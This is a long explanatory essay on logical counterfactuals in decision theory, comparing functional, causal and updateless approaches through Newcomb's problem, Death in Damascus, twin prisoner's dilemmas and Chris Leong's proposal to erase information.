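Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless describe causal decision theory as relying on impossible interventions. They imagine asking a causal agent, after it has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor, what would have happened if it had taken one. It answers that it would have left with nothing, which would mean the predictor had made a mistake. Schwarz objects that causal decision theorists need not imagine a body acting against its decision function. He would have thought that when they ask what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine that the person's decision function chooses one box too. A mistake by a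 perfect predictor also contradicts the description of the problem, not mathematics, and a mistake by a predictor who is right 99% of the time contradicts neither.

The more serious complaint is that the cut discards information the agent has. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularized among philosophers, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death perfectly predicts which city the man will be in, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. The man will die in either city, so he should stay and save the $1,000.

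An agent that cuts at the act holds Death's destination fixed. If it expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks safe, and if it expects to flee to Aleppo, Damascus does. The philosopher James Joyce proposed that such an agent should settle on probabilities that make its options equally attractive. If Death goes to Damascus with probability p, staying is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 and fleeing is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when p is 0.5005, so the agent stays with a probability of 50.05%. It calculates as though it had about an even chance of surviving, although it knows that it has none. If someone offers it a random coin that Death can't predict for $1, it declines because the coin seems to add nothing, even though using the coin would give it a real 50% chance of survival.

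Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would not agree that their theory gets cases like this wrong. But refusing the coin is hard to defend when the agent itself believes the coin would save its life half the time.

When the cut is made at the program's output, the variable can stand for either the output of a mathematical function or a physical fact about this particular agent, such as how it is disposed to choose. On the first reading, any other value is impossible, so the agent has to reason about a logical counterfactual again. On the second, another value is false but possible. The calculations above give the same results on both readings, provided that the forecast depends on the variable in the same way.

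On the physical reading, that dependence is an open question. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, but none from the act to the prediction. The arrow's strength depends on what the predictor looks at. Age, sex and education may have shaped the agent's decision theory, but a predictor who relies on these alone will make the same forecast even if someone changes the theory from outside. Eye movements, body language and neural activity may be effects of the decision theory, so a predictor who uses them can adjust the forecast when the theory changes.

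Let e be the amount by which switching the agent from taking both boxes to taking one would raise the chance of the million. Taking one box then gains e × $1,000,000 − $1,000. In the calculation above, e was 0.98. For the predictor who goes by age, sex and education, e is 0, so the agent does $1,000 better by taking both boxes, as it does when the cut is at the act. Both predictors could have been right 99% of the time so far, so the agent can't tell from accuracy alone what its disposition affects.

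The two cuts also correspond to different questions. Schwarz points out that if box B is in fact empty, the natural answer to "what would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get an empty box. He recommends that functional decision theorists talk only about what would happen if the theory recommended something else, not about what would happen if the agent acted differently. This seems right, especially for blackmail. The functional agent values refusing to pay largely because of a scenario where no threat arrives, so there is nothing to refuse.

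### A node for the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein describe how an agent could use the mathematical reading. The agent needs a graph with logical connections as well as causal ones, and a node for the output of its own algorithm.

1. For each available action, set the algorithm's node to that action.
2. Carry the change through to everything that depends on the node.
3. Record the expected payoff.
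4. Take the action with the highest one.

In the longer version of Soares and Fallenstein's work, the agent compares whole policies by setting the node to each one, then does what the best policy prescribes for its observations.

In the prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, arrows run from their shared algorithm to both moves. Setting the algorithm's node to "cooperate" gives each player 2, and setting it to "defect" gives each 1, so the agent cooperates. The graph can also represent an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The opponent's move then depends on the algorithm and on a separate source of randomness. With the same payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The agent still cooperates, as it would against any opponent who copies it more than 75% of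 the time.

Soares and Fallenstein see two obstacles. The first is building the graph. An accurate description of a computer contains transistors, but no part labeled "the agent's action". Someone has to simplify the description until the action is a single node, which is hard if, for example, the agent is spread over several machines. Simplifying can also remove details that matter. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A model without the transistors may be unable to represent this danger.

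Cutting the model at the algorithm raises the same difficulties as cutting it at the act. It also requires a way to distinguish an algorithm from the hardware that runs it, and to recognise the same algorithm when an opponent has disguised it or written it in another programming language.

The second obstacle is working out how the change affects the rest of the graph. If the agent's algorithm returns something else, an algorithm that does what the agent does 80% of the time is clearly affected. It is much less clear what happens to an algorithm that never refers to the agent's but tends to agree with it, or to the algorithm of someone who predicts the agent from an imperfect model. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an account of how changing one logical fact affects another but had none, which was a reason for turning to the proof-based procedure described earlier.

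### The policy as a variable of its own

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates the agent's policy from its act. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first responds to its direct influences. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which amounts to its policy when the agent has only one decision to make. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism.

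Let D be the decision, R the decision rule, O what the agent has observed and U the payoff, and let "do" mark an intervention. Three decision theories then maximise three different quantities:

- Evidential: E( U | D = d, O = o )
- Causal: E( U | do(D = d), O = o )
- Functional: E( U | do(R = r) )

The functional agent cuts at the rule and ignores its observations, which makes it updateless. It also uses a model whose arrows stand for logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues treat these as separate features and combine them in every possible way. They test the six resulting theories on Newcomb's problem, on a version with two transparent boxes, and on a prisoner's dilemma between twins with the same source code. In the transparent version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take only box B when it sees that B is full.

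| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Functional, using observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The fifth row matters most for avoiding logical counterfactuals. An updateless causal agent cuts at its own policy, treated as a physical fact, so it doesn't have to suppose anything impossible, and it still takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. This works only if it ignores what it sees when choosing the policy. If it took as given that box B is full, it would still want the extra $1,000. In the transparent version, agents that take both boxes on seeing the million earn about $11,000 on average. Agents that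 commit to leaving the $1,000 when box B is full average $990,010, which includes the $1,000 they take in the 1% of cases where box B is empty.

Treating the policy as a variable also helps to state such problems properly. Suppose the predictor had to forecast the agent's actual choice, and the agent followed the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing". Every forecast would be wrong. In the graph, the decision and the prediction would influence each other, creating a loop that causal models of this kind don't allow. If the prediction depends on the decision rule instead, the loop disappears.

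With a cut at the physical policy, an agent facing its twin can suppose that its own machine compiled their shared source code into a different policy. The twin's machine still compiles its copy as before, so the twin's move doesn't change and the agent defects. According to MacDermott and colleagues, to cooperate the agent must suppose that the code compiles differently everywhere, which is an intervention on a logical variable.

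A case from Soares and Fallenstein has the same structure. A researcher steals a copy of an agent's original source code, and can then release a virus that costs the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if the code shows that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse, but this would not physically affect the stolen copy. The agent reasons that if the copy shows an agent that pays, the researcher will release the virus whether or not the agent rewrites itself, and refusing would then cost $50 million more than paying. It therefore leaves itself as it is, and the researcher predicts this from the copy and releases the virus. An agent certain that it would be blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten to refuse.

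In both cases, a cut further back would link the agent to the copies without supposing anything impossible. The twins' machines compiled the same file, and the stolen code is a copy of the agent's own. If the agent supposes that the original file was different, as in policy-dependent source code, the copies change too. But this works only where a physical chain connects them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one of them made by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Editing the history of one calculator doesn't change the other. If two agents match in this way and ought to treat their choices as linked, the cut has to be made at the mathematics.

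### Deciding where the arrows go

An agent can use a graph to work out the consequences of any cut, but somebody has to draw the graph first. Suppose that a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink and both display 7336 as the answer to the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares want the answers to vary together when the agent supposes a different sum. They don't want the colours to vary together, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if someone had bought a green one in Paris. To draw the arrows correctly, a person must already know what would change. Deciding which arrows lead out of A's node is therefore no easier than deciding what would be different if A returned Y.

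Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theory also needs a graph, and that people do well enough without a theory of how to draw one. People can notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on the prediction. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that causal decision theory has the advantage here, because Pearl has explained how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, and nobody has explained how to work out logical ones.

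MacDermott and colleagues describe what the experiments would be. For a cut at the act, an experimenter finds agents similar to the one deciding, assigns them actions at random and records their payoffs. The experimenter has to stand outside the situation so that a predictor can't foresee the assignments. For a cut at the policy, the experimenter assigns decision rules instead. No comparable experiment exists for a logical variable, since nobody can assign a function a different output at random. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how followers of functional decision theory could find out what they need to know. MacDermott and colleagues call this the theory's epistemic problem, and think that solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

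They suggest updateless evidential decision theory as an adequate substitute. It makes the same choices as functional decision theory in every case in the table above, and seems to differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. Its users don't need the arrows, because they only have to observe which decision rules go with which payoffs. But it again becomes hard to estimate the value of an action that no agent, or only a very odd one, ever takes.

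The objection is therefore strong against the mathematical cut but much weaker against the physical policy cut, because experiments can test the physical cut's arrows. Experiments still wouldn't settle what to do in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes would do better in a trial that assigns acts, and taking one would do better in a trial that assigns policies, provided the predictor can examine the assigned policies. Both trials would be sound, and the agent would still have to decide which one resembles its own choice.

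### Surroundings that inspect the agent

If a cut sets the act to Y but leaves everything earlier unchanged, the act no longer matches the agent's inner state just before it, which still points to X. One commenter in a forum discussion of counterfactuals objected that something in the environment might inspect that state, realize it was in an imagined scenario, and behave absurdly to mislead the agent about what Y would lead to.

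An invented example shows how this could be profitable. A robot earns $10 for X and nothing for Y. Its planner stores the chosen action in memory just before the arm moves. A rival who wants the robot to choose Y promises to pay it $1,000 if the memory contains X but the arm does Y. While the robot works properly, the arm does the action stored in memory, so the rival never has to pay.

The robot evaluates its options by cutting the model at the arm, which leaves the memory unchanged. If the memory contains X with probability q, then Y is worth $1,000 × q and X is worth $10. Y looks better whenever q is above 1%. A robot that expects to choose X therefore chooses Y, its memory then contains Y, and it gets nothing. If it follows Joyce's advice and settles where the options look equally good, it takes X only 1% of the time and earns 10 cents on average.

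Another participant replied that surgery is an operation on a model, so the edited scenario doesn't have to exist, and that experimenters perform such surgery successfully whenever they randomise. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper. This answers the complaint that the edited scenario is unreal, but it doesn't help the robot, whose imagined scenarios have the wrong payoffs. The commenter granted that the models are good enough for experiments, but worried that nobody can say what the models approximate, and that this problem extends to ordinary bargaining and to most games whose players can think about one another.

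Designers usually avoid the problem by assuming that nothing in the environment examines the agent's inner workings. That assumption is reasonable for a robot alone in a warehouse, but much less so for a program whose code other people can read.

The robot could also move the cut from the arm to the planner's choice, so that the memory and the arm change together. X is then worth $10 and Y nothing, so the promise has no effect. But the rival could read the code instead of the memory, and promise to pay if the planner chooses Y while running a program that returns X. The robot would then have to cut at the code, and the rival could turn to the programmers' records. Each move puts the mismatch further in the past, where fewer agents are likely to look for it and base their behaviour on it, and this may be enough for a designer if the cut is physical.

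Moving the cut doesn't help in the same way if the rival runs A and compares the result with what the robot does. The commenter noted that the model must then also edit the conclusion the rival will reach. Cutting at the mathematical function does this if the graph has an arrow from the function to the rival's calculation. But the rival can go through that calculation line by line, and the lines still lead to X unless the model changes them too.

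## Leaving out what the agent knows about its own choice

A rival who runs A can undermine these edits because anyone can calculate A's output. But an agent that hasn't calculated it yet has nothing to edit. Some people conclude that an agent faces no contradiction while it is still deciding. Chris Leong, who has written forum posts on the subject, adds that an agent that knows too much can return to that position by setting aside some of its knowledge.

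### Suppositions the agent has not ruled out

While Taylor's robot is deciding, it can't tell whether A returns X or Y. One of the two is mathematically impossible, but the robot doesn't know which, so it can suppose either without contradicting anything it has worked out.

One forum proposal turns this into a test called the epistemic criterion. A logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if it is consistent with what the agent knows or, in another wording, if the agent doesn't explicitly know it to be false. Explicit knowledge includes only what the agent has already worked out or could work out with negligible effort.

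The proposal's example is the number 3,871. Someone who hasn't tried to factorise it can suppose that it is prime and infer that the only prime factors of 11,613, or 3 × 3,871, are 3 and 3,871. If they later find that 3,871 is 7 × 7 × 79, they drop the supposition and every conclusion that depends only on it. Supposing that 2 + 2 is 5 is different, because they already know that it is false and can see how it would conflict with almost every other sum.

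The two wordings of the criterion are not equivalent, because only the second allows someone who knows the rules of arithmetic to suppose that 3871 is prime. Those rules imply that it isn't, so the person already has premises that contradict the supposition.

With that wording, the criterion suits an agent that is still deciding. For example, suppose the robot faces Newcomb's problem and knows that the predictor ran A. If the robot assumes that A returns "one box", it can infer that the predictor forecast one box, and likewise for "both boxes". It can make these inferences without a special theory of how one mathematical fact depends on another.

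But the criterion only determines which suppositions the agent may start from. The robot could then run A, reach a contradiction, and have to abandon the supposition. A commenter on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, one of Leong's posts, described an agent's counterfactuals as a finite tree of the theorems it will prove before deciding, inside the infinite tree of everything provable. The agent shapes its own tree by exploring some directions further than others, so the consequences of an action depend partly on where the agent happens to look. Someone replying to another post, *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals*, agreed that such suppositions make sense only for agents with limited reasoning, but added that nobody has a satisfactory theory of limited reasoning.

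Taylor answers the argument from ignorance by saying that determinism and known source code are the conditions that motivate the problem, so setting them aside replaces the problem with a different one. This is a good answer for the later robot, which has run the simulation and still wants to know whether it could have taken Y.

It is less effective for the robot that is still deciding. Another commenter on Leong's post pointed out that in the Game of Life, a simple deterministic grid world, you can build a computer that holds an exact compressed description of the whole world, including itself. This computer meets both of Taylor's conditions, but it may not have worked out what the description implies about its next action. Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism relies on the same gap between having a description and knowing what it implies.

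### Which agents need an impossible supposition

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek gives a different argument that most agents escape the problem. Kocurek points out that the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" is ambiguous. Suppose, for example, that someone's raffle ticket has the number 17. The number 17 could not have been even, but the number on their ticket could have been, because they could have bought a different ticket.

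"If my algorithm recommended one box" can be read in the same two ways. If "my algorithm" means the function the agent actually uses, that function could not have given a different output. If it means whichever function the agent uses in the imagined situation, the supposition is ordinary, because the agent could have used a different function. Kocurek argues that the second reading gives functional decision theory the verdicts its supporters want: take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the lesion case and stay in Damascus.

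The two readings give the same results only under a strong assumption, Counterfactual Robustness, together with some modest ones. Let d be the function that the agent actually uses, and let D be whichever function it uses in the imagined situation. The strong assumption is that

P( D = d, supposing that D recommends a ) = P( D = d, supposing that d recommends a ) = 1.

The agent is certain that it would still be using d, whatever its function recommended. People rarely meet this condition, because they can't observe their own decision procedures. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as someone who has learned theirs through years of therapy or invasive brain scans. The assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their source code, which are the agents Yudkowsky and Soares's theory was meant for.

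Even for these agents, the assumption doesn't follow from self-knowledge. A robot that accepts policy-dependent source code is certain that it runs A, but doesn't think it would still have been running A if it had taken Y. Kocurek also notes that the assumption violates the Strangeness of Impossibility, the condition that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. An artificial agent therefore has to suppose something impossible only if its designers insist on holding its program fixed. Designers who let the program vary still have to decide which other program the agent would have been running.

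Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved even under the strong assumption. Schwarz raised the worry that probabilities stop behaving properly when an agent supposes something impossible. If the agent supposes that a box is both full and not full, "full" and "not full" each get a probability of 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 1. Kocurek answers by separating the agent's "not" from the theorist's. Under the supposition, the agent may use the word in an unusual way, so that "full and not full" has a probability of 1 in its own language. The theorist's "not" keeps its ordinary meaning, so a contradiction in the theorist's language still has a probability of 0.

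The other worry is how an agent could tell which of these conditionals are true. Kocurek draws on his and Jerzak's theory in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, in which supposing the first half of such a conditional changes the meanings of words. To evaluate the conditional, the agent looks for combinations of a world and an interpretation that make the first half true, then checks whether the second half is true in each. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial and error which rankings of worlds, or which graphs, give the best results in typical situations.

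Kocurek answers the first worry but only partly answers the second. There are vastly many possible interpretations, and Kocurek concedes that context determines which are reasonable and that the problem "in a sense" remains. The agent would still have to choose between interpretations, just as it would have to rank impossible worlds.

### Trivial decision problems

Leong starts from the opposite case, where the agent knows too much for the argument from ignorance to help. *Reference Post*, a short forum entry, defines a trivial decision problem as one where the agent can take only one option. The only possible answer to what the agent should do is then that option. Any problem that completely specifies both the world and the agent is trivial in this sense.

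Much less information can settle what an agent does. Chris Leong (2019) points out in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that when one option is best, knowing only that the agent maximises its payoff is enough. An outsider can still ask which choice would earn the most, because the outsider's goals don't limit what kind of agent is in the problem. An agent that knows it is a maximiser can only ask which choice earns the most for a maximiser, and there is only one choice a maximiser could make.

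An agent can treat a decision as trivial for one purpose and open for another, but not both at once. *Reference Post* illustrates this with a student who has an exam in a week. The student reasons that the result has been settled since the beginning of time, and goes to the beach. The student mistakenly treats the result as fixed while treating revision and the beach as open options. If the past settles the result, it also settles whether the student revises. A student who is comparing the options has to pair each one with its own result.

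To get several options back, Leong proposes erasing information:

1. List the outcomes that are consistent with everything known.
2. If there are several, choose the best.
3. If there is only one, erase some information about the agent, along with anything that would reveal it, until several outcomes are consistent. Then choose the best.

If no erasure produces several consistent outcomes, Leong would say there was no decision problem. He calls the consistent alternatives raw counterfactuals, and he regards the interventions of causal decision theory as approximations to them. In his view, the approximations are easier to use because they don't require rewriting the agent's past, but they fail in Newcomb's problem, where that past influenced the forecast.

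### The Co-operation Game

In Leong's Co-operation Game, two players each choose A or B. Each gets 10 if both choose A, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 is going to choose A. Player 2 may learn either that the two players will make the same choice or that Player 1 will choose A.

| What Player 2 knows | Consistent outcomes (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoff to Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The choices will match | A, A or B, B | 10 or 0 |
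| Player 1 will choose A | A, A or A, B | 10 or 0 |
| Both facts | A, A | 10 |

Player 2 chooses A in the first two cases, but for different reasons. In the first, Player 1's choice seems to vary with Player 2's, and in the second it seems fixed. Player 1 and the game are the same in both cases, and only what Player 2 has heard differs. *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* concludes from this that logical counterfactuals have more to do with an agent's knowledge than with the physical state of the world.

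In the third case, only one outcome is left, and Leong's original post treats the problem as trivial and stops there. A comment below the post adds that to ask which decision is best, we have to construct a new situation without the knowledge of what Player 2 will choose. Here is an illustration of that step. We know Player 2's choice only because the two known facts together imply it, so we have to erase at least one of them. Erasing "Player 1 will choose A" brings back the first row of the table, and erasing "the choices will match" brings back the second. Player 2 should choose A either way, so it doesn't matter which fact we erase.

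It matters once the payoffs change. Suppose Player 2 gets 12 for choosing B when Player 1 chooses A, and the other payoffs stay the same.

- If we erase "Player 1 will choose A", Player 2 compares 10 for A with 0 for B, and chooses A.
- If we erase "the choices will match", Player 2 compares 10 for A with 12 for B, and chooses B.

Both erasures leave a consistent problem with two options, which is all the method requires, but they lead to opposite choices. One sign that something is wrong with the second is that a player who would choose B after hearing both facts could never truthfully be told both, because the choices would not match. But rejecting the second erasure for this reason means asking what a different kind of player would have heard, which goes beyond looking for consistent outcomes.

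### Erasing a full box

The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes is similar. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees the million in box B can infer that it will take only that box.

Leong erases the agent's choice from the problem, along with the fact that the agent sees a full box, because seeing it reveals the choice. Two kinds of agent are then possible. An agent that takes only box B finds the million there and leaves with it, while an agent that would take both boxes finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. The first does better, so Leong recommends taking one box.

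The original question was about the winnings of an agent looking at a million dollars, but this comparison counts the winnings of whoever leaves the room, whatever they saw. The predictor also has to forecast what the second kind of agent would do on seeing a full box, although no such agent can see one. In Leong's solution, the predictor works out how the agent's program responds to an input representing a full box. The program can respond to that input even if the situation it describes could never arise.

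Erasing too much causes a different problem. Suppose that an agent that takes one box is then offered $1,000 or $2,000, and an agent that takes both is offered nothing or $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, taking one box no longer has a definite value, because some agents would go on to accept the smaller offer. Leong therefore compares whole policies. Adding up the money gives these totals:

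| Policy | Total |
|---|---|
| One box, then $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box, then $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Both boxes, then nothing | $1,000 |
| Both boxes, then $10 million | $10,001,000 |

The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. An agent that looked only at the first choice would have taken one box.

When choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten, Leong's agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the ten. It doesn't need to explore at random, and spurious proofs can't arise because it has forgotten its own program and can't prove anything about it. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten this information while still having it.

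But the agent has to forget its program as well as its choice. If it kept a copy of A, it could run A and recover what it had erased. Leong's general formula avoids this by replacing the original function everywhere it appears with one that gives the other output and has "certain as of yet unstated similarities" to the original. This is close to policy-dependent source code, and it likewise doesn't settle which function to use.

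Erasure also works best when payoffs depend only on what the agent does or what others predict it will do. In Troll Bridge, the troll's response also depends on why the agent crosses, so crossing would have no definite payoff if the agent erased its reasons.

### Who decides what to forget

A commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* asked whether there was any way to choose the erasures other than by hand. A decision theorist can work them out by hand from outside the problem, but the agent in the problem doesn't have that outside view. Leong answered that he would be pleased even with a method that worked only by hand, because it would make the assumptions behind people's intuitions explicit and give critics something specific to criticize.

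Participants in the same discussion also debated whether erasure is necessary. One argued that an agent can sensibly consider an action it knows it won't take. In this participant's example, Omega cooks dinner, choosing only from dishes it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something you dislike, you know you will eat it. You should still be someone who would refuse, because then Omega would never have served it. On this view, decisions are "for making bad outcomes inconsistent".

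Leong objected that nothing determines which inconsistent actions such an agent should consider. The participant replied that this was easy, because a robot comes with a list of possible actions, and that the hard part was working out the consequences of the ones it won't take. They thought Leong's own proposal had so many adjustable parts that it hardly reduced the problem. Leong had said that a rule for forgetting would provide logical counterfactuals with no further work, and the participant compared this to saying that logical counterfactuals would provide a decision theory with no further work. Leong admitted he had exaggerated slightly, but pointed out that broad ethical theories also have many adjustable parts and that his idea was at a very early stage.

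Leong and the participant were partly working on different tasks. The participant wanted to design an agent for a world with a gap where the agent goes. Leong wanted to judge whether a real agent chose well, given a complete description of the world that includes the agent. A list of actions is enough for designing an agent but not for judging one, because we may want to fault an agent for never considering the best action. The dinner example is not evidence for either side. If we erase the fact that Omega has served the dish, we can compare someone who would eat it with someone who would refuse, and refusing turns out better.

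### Convention

Leong later became dissatisfied with his treatment of the transparent boxes. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he lists three assumptions that can't all hold for an agent that takes both boxes: the agent sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor expects the agent to take one box, and the predictor is perfect. Leong doesn't calculate what follows from relaxing each assumption, but this is easy to do.

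| Assumption relaxed | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The million depends on the forecast | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor is perfect | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the last two rows, the full box stays in front of the agent, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Taking one box is better only in the first row. The disagreement about this problem is entirely about which assumption to relax.

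Leong now weakens the first assumption rather than deleting it. The new version is "the agent sees the million, or the predictor simulates the agent seeing it". This makes it easier to argue that the problem is still the same. He adds that what counts as the same problem is a matter of social convention, which no mathematical proof could settle.

One reader answered with a short computer program in which an agent takes both boxes without any inconsistency, and challenged Leong to find a false premise. Leong didn't dispute the program, but replied that in the usual statement of the problem the agent itself sees a full box, whereas the program also lets a simulated agent see one. He said this change needs a justification. The reader then agreed that they had no real disagreement, since Leong was trying to justify what people were already doing.

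In *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*, Leong looks at how readers infer from a problem's wording what to hold fixed. "Omega is a perfect predictor" suggests that Omega would be right whatever the agent chose. "You learn from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly" may apply only to what actually happens. "The first box always contains $1,000" seems to cover every imagined case, but this is less clear without "always". Describing something as a rule of the game also suggests that it holds in every imagined case, because people don't expect the rules to change with a player's move.

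Leong recognises that this counts against erasure. If the problem's wording already indicates which facts apply to every option, nobody needs to erase anything. If it doesn't, the problem is ambiguous, and the solution is to ask what its author meant.

This is a convincing account of puzzles that people write for one another. It is much less useful to a robot that has read its own program, because the robot's situation has no author to ask about the wording. Leong himself says it should seem puzzling for a good decision to depend on convention. With the transparent boxes, whether to give up $1,000 in plain view would depend on a convention.

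### Explaining counterfactuals without using them

Leong went on to argue that counterfactuals make sense only from within a perspective that already uses them. They don't seem to exist in any literal sense, yet people can't do without them. Even a mechanical rule for handling symbols takes the form "if you are given this string, do that", and it applies to strings nobody will ever supply. He accepts that the explanation is circular but thinks this may be no worse than stopping at a point that can't be justified further.

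Leong offered $1,000 for the best post engaging with this idea, for or against. One commenter on the announcement thought that counterfactual reasoning was just something brains do with their models of the world. Asked whether a rainbow-coloured tree has green leaves, a person draws on what they know about cartoons and about photosynthesis, and answers according to whichever influence is stronger. On this view, there is no deeper, correct kind of counterfactual reasoning to find, and what to do in Newcomb's problem is a question for decision theory. Leong replied that studying how people do reason was only a first step towards what he wanted to know, which was how they should reason.

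Another commenter saw nothing special about counterfactuals, because any attempt to justify a belief either goes in a circle or stops. In this commenter's view, the purpose the belief serves ends the regress. Leong agreed in part, but thought counterfactuals were harder to avoid than most concepts, since explaining what a chair is doesn't require the concept of a chair in the way that explaining counterfactuals requires counterfactuals. A third commenter rejected Newcomb's problem as a test of decision theories, and was content for a mathematical system to rest on clearly identified starting points that nobody tries to justify.

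Taylor also took part and referred Leong to the two alternatives to logical counterfactuals. Leong now agreed that logical counterfactuals make no sense if taken literally. He thought policy-dependent source code might be promising and had become more open to counterfactual nonrealism. But he still wanted to know what justified either one, and he believed this question led back to the circle.

In a related discussion, someone argued that predictions and counterfactuals use the same mechanism. A model calculates an output from an input in the same way whether or not what the input describes ever happens. An agent with perfect knowledge could pretend to know less and use a simpler model. This explains how a machine could produce counterfactuals without having a concept of them, but not which simpler model it should use.

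Erasure becomes circular at this point. Leong describes it as forgetting specific information "that doesn't affect the outcome". To find out whether a piece of information affects the outcome, the agent has to ask what would have happened if that information had been different, but it was erasing information to answer that kind of question. Goodman's definition of the facts to keep was circular for the same reason.

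## Simulating each option in a separate world model

An agent that erases information has to work out which information matters. It could instead keep everything it knows and examine each option in a separate model of the world. People seem to do something like this when they imagine an action they don't intend to take. Participants in the discussion of Taylor's argument suggested that an agent could either keep the hypothesis that it takes a given option in a sandbox, away from its actual beliefs, or use that hypothesis as the starting state of a simulation.

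### Keeping the hypothesis in a compartment

The participant who argued for the sandbox began from the fact that people can reason coherently about counterfactuals. On this view, a hypothesis conflicts with what actually happened but not with itself, so a contradiction arises only when someone mixes it into their model of reality. A person can believe that the vase is broken and also reason about what would follow if it weren't, as long as they keep the two claims in separate sets of beliefs.

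Taylor answered that the robot's hypothesis does contradict itself, because anyone who supposes that A returns Y can still calculate, inside the compartment, that A returns X. The compartment keeps the contradiction from spreading to the robot's other beliefs, but explosion still stops the robot from learning anything about Y.

The participant objected that Taylor was assuming the robot has to imagine the situation in full detail. This suggests that a useful compartment would leave some details out. For example, the robot could include the warehouse, its own arm and the statement that the arm does Y, but leave out program A. Nobody can calculate what A returns from a description that doesn't contain A, so there is no contradiction.

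The robot still had to decide what to put in the compartment, and leaving A out of a copy has the same effect as deleting it from the original. The commenter who sorted the responses into schools thought that sandboxing might be one way to edit the premises first, and might differ only in how its supporters describe it. This seems logically right, but sandboxing differs in practice because the robot never changes its real beliefs, so it can open a compartment for each option and discard them all afterwards.

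### Starting a simulation from any state

The same commenter added the school that relies on simulation. An agent with three possible actions runs three simulations, each starting with the agent taking a different action. A forecaster could likewise start a weather model with a metre of snow in the Sahara. The model would calculate how fast the snow melts without having to simulate how it got there.

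A simulation only calculates what comes after the robot's action, so it can't conclude from that action that arithmetic is inconsistent. A logical reasoning engine can, because when it is told "the robot takes Y", it can draw conclusions about what led to Y as easily as about what follows from it. Eisenstat blamed conclusions about causes for the failure of proof-length rules.

However, a simulated agent might reason backwards. Suppose an agent simulates action B, and the simulated agent is self-aware. The simulated agent calculates that an optimal agent would have chosen A when the simulation began, yet it is doing B. According to the commenter, inferring a contradiction would be a category error, because the optimal choice is the result of a calculation, while B is part of a starting state that someone supplied. Similarly, a chess player given a puzzle may notice that no competent players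 would have reached the position. The player can infer something about where the position came from, but nothing about the rules of chess.

The commenter is right that the mismatch isn't a contradiction, but the simulated agent can still correctly infer from it that something outside its world chose its action. If the agent or anyone observing it then behaves differently, the simulation's forecast for B will be misleading, even though calling the mismatch a contradiction is a category error. This is the earlier objection about surroundings that inspect the agent.

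Supplying a starting state is also a kind of edit, since the simulated state is usually the real one with the action changed. The commenter was unsure whether this school was distinct from the sandbox. But the agent has to choose the moment at which a simulation begins.

### Before or after the prediction

In Newcomb's problem, a lot can depend on that choice. Suppose an agent runs one simulation of taking only box B and another of taking both boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

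If the simulations start after the prediction, the contents of box B are part of the starting state. The agent doesn't know whether the box is full, so it simulates each option many times, with the box full in the same share of runs for both. Taking both boxes then earns $1,000 more on average than taking only box B.

If the simulations start before the prediction, the simulated predictor hasn't studied the agent yet. If the agent has replaced its program with one that takes only box B, the predictor nearly always fills the box. But if the agent has left its program in place and intends to override its movements later, she studies the same program under both options, so her prediction doesn't depend on the choice.

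| Start of the simulation | What the agent changes | Gain from taking only B |
|---|---|---|
| After the prediction | Its movement | −$1,000 |
| Before the prediction | Its movement, later on | −$1,000 |
| Before the prediction | Its program | $979,000 |

These are the same gains and losses as for the two cuts in a causal model. Every starting state is a legitimate input and no simulation contains a contradiction, so the principle that an agent may start from any state doesn't determine which one it should use. An agent that wants to know what will happen next would naturally start from the present and take both boxes.

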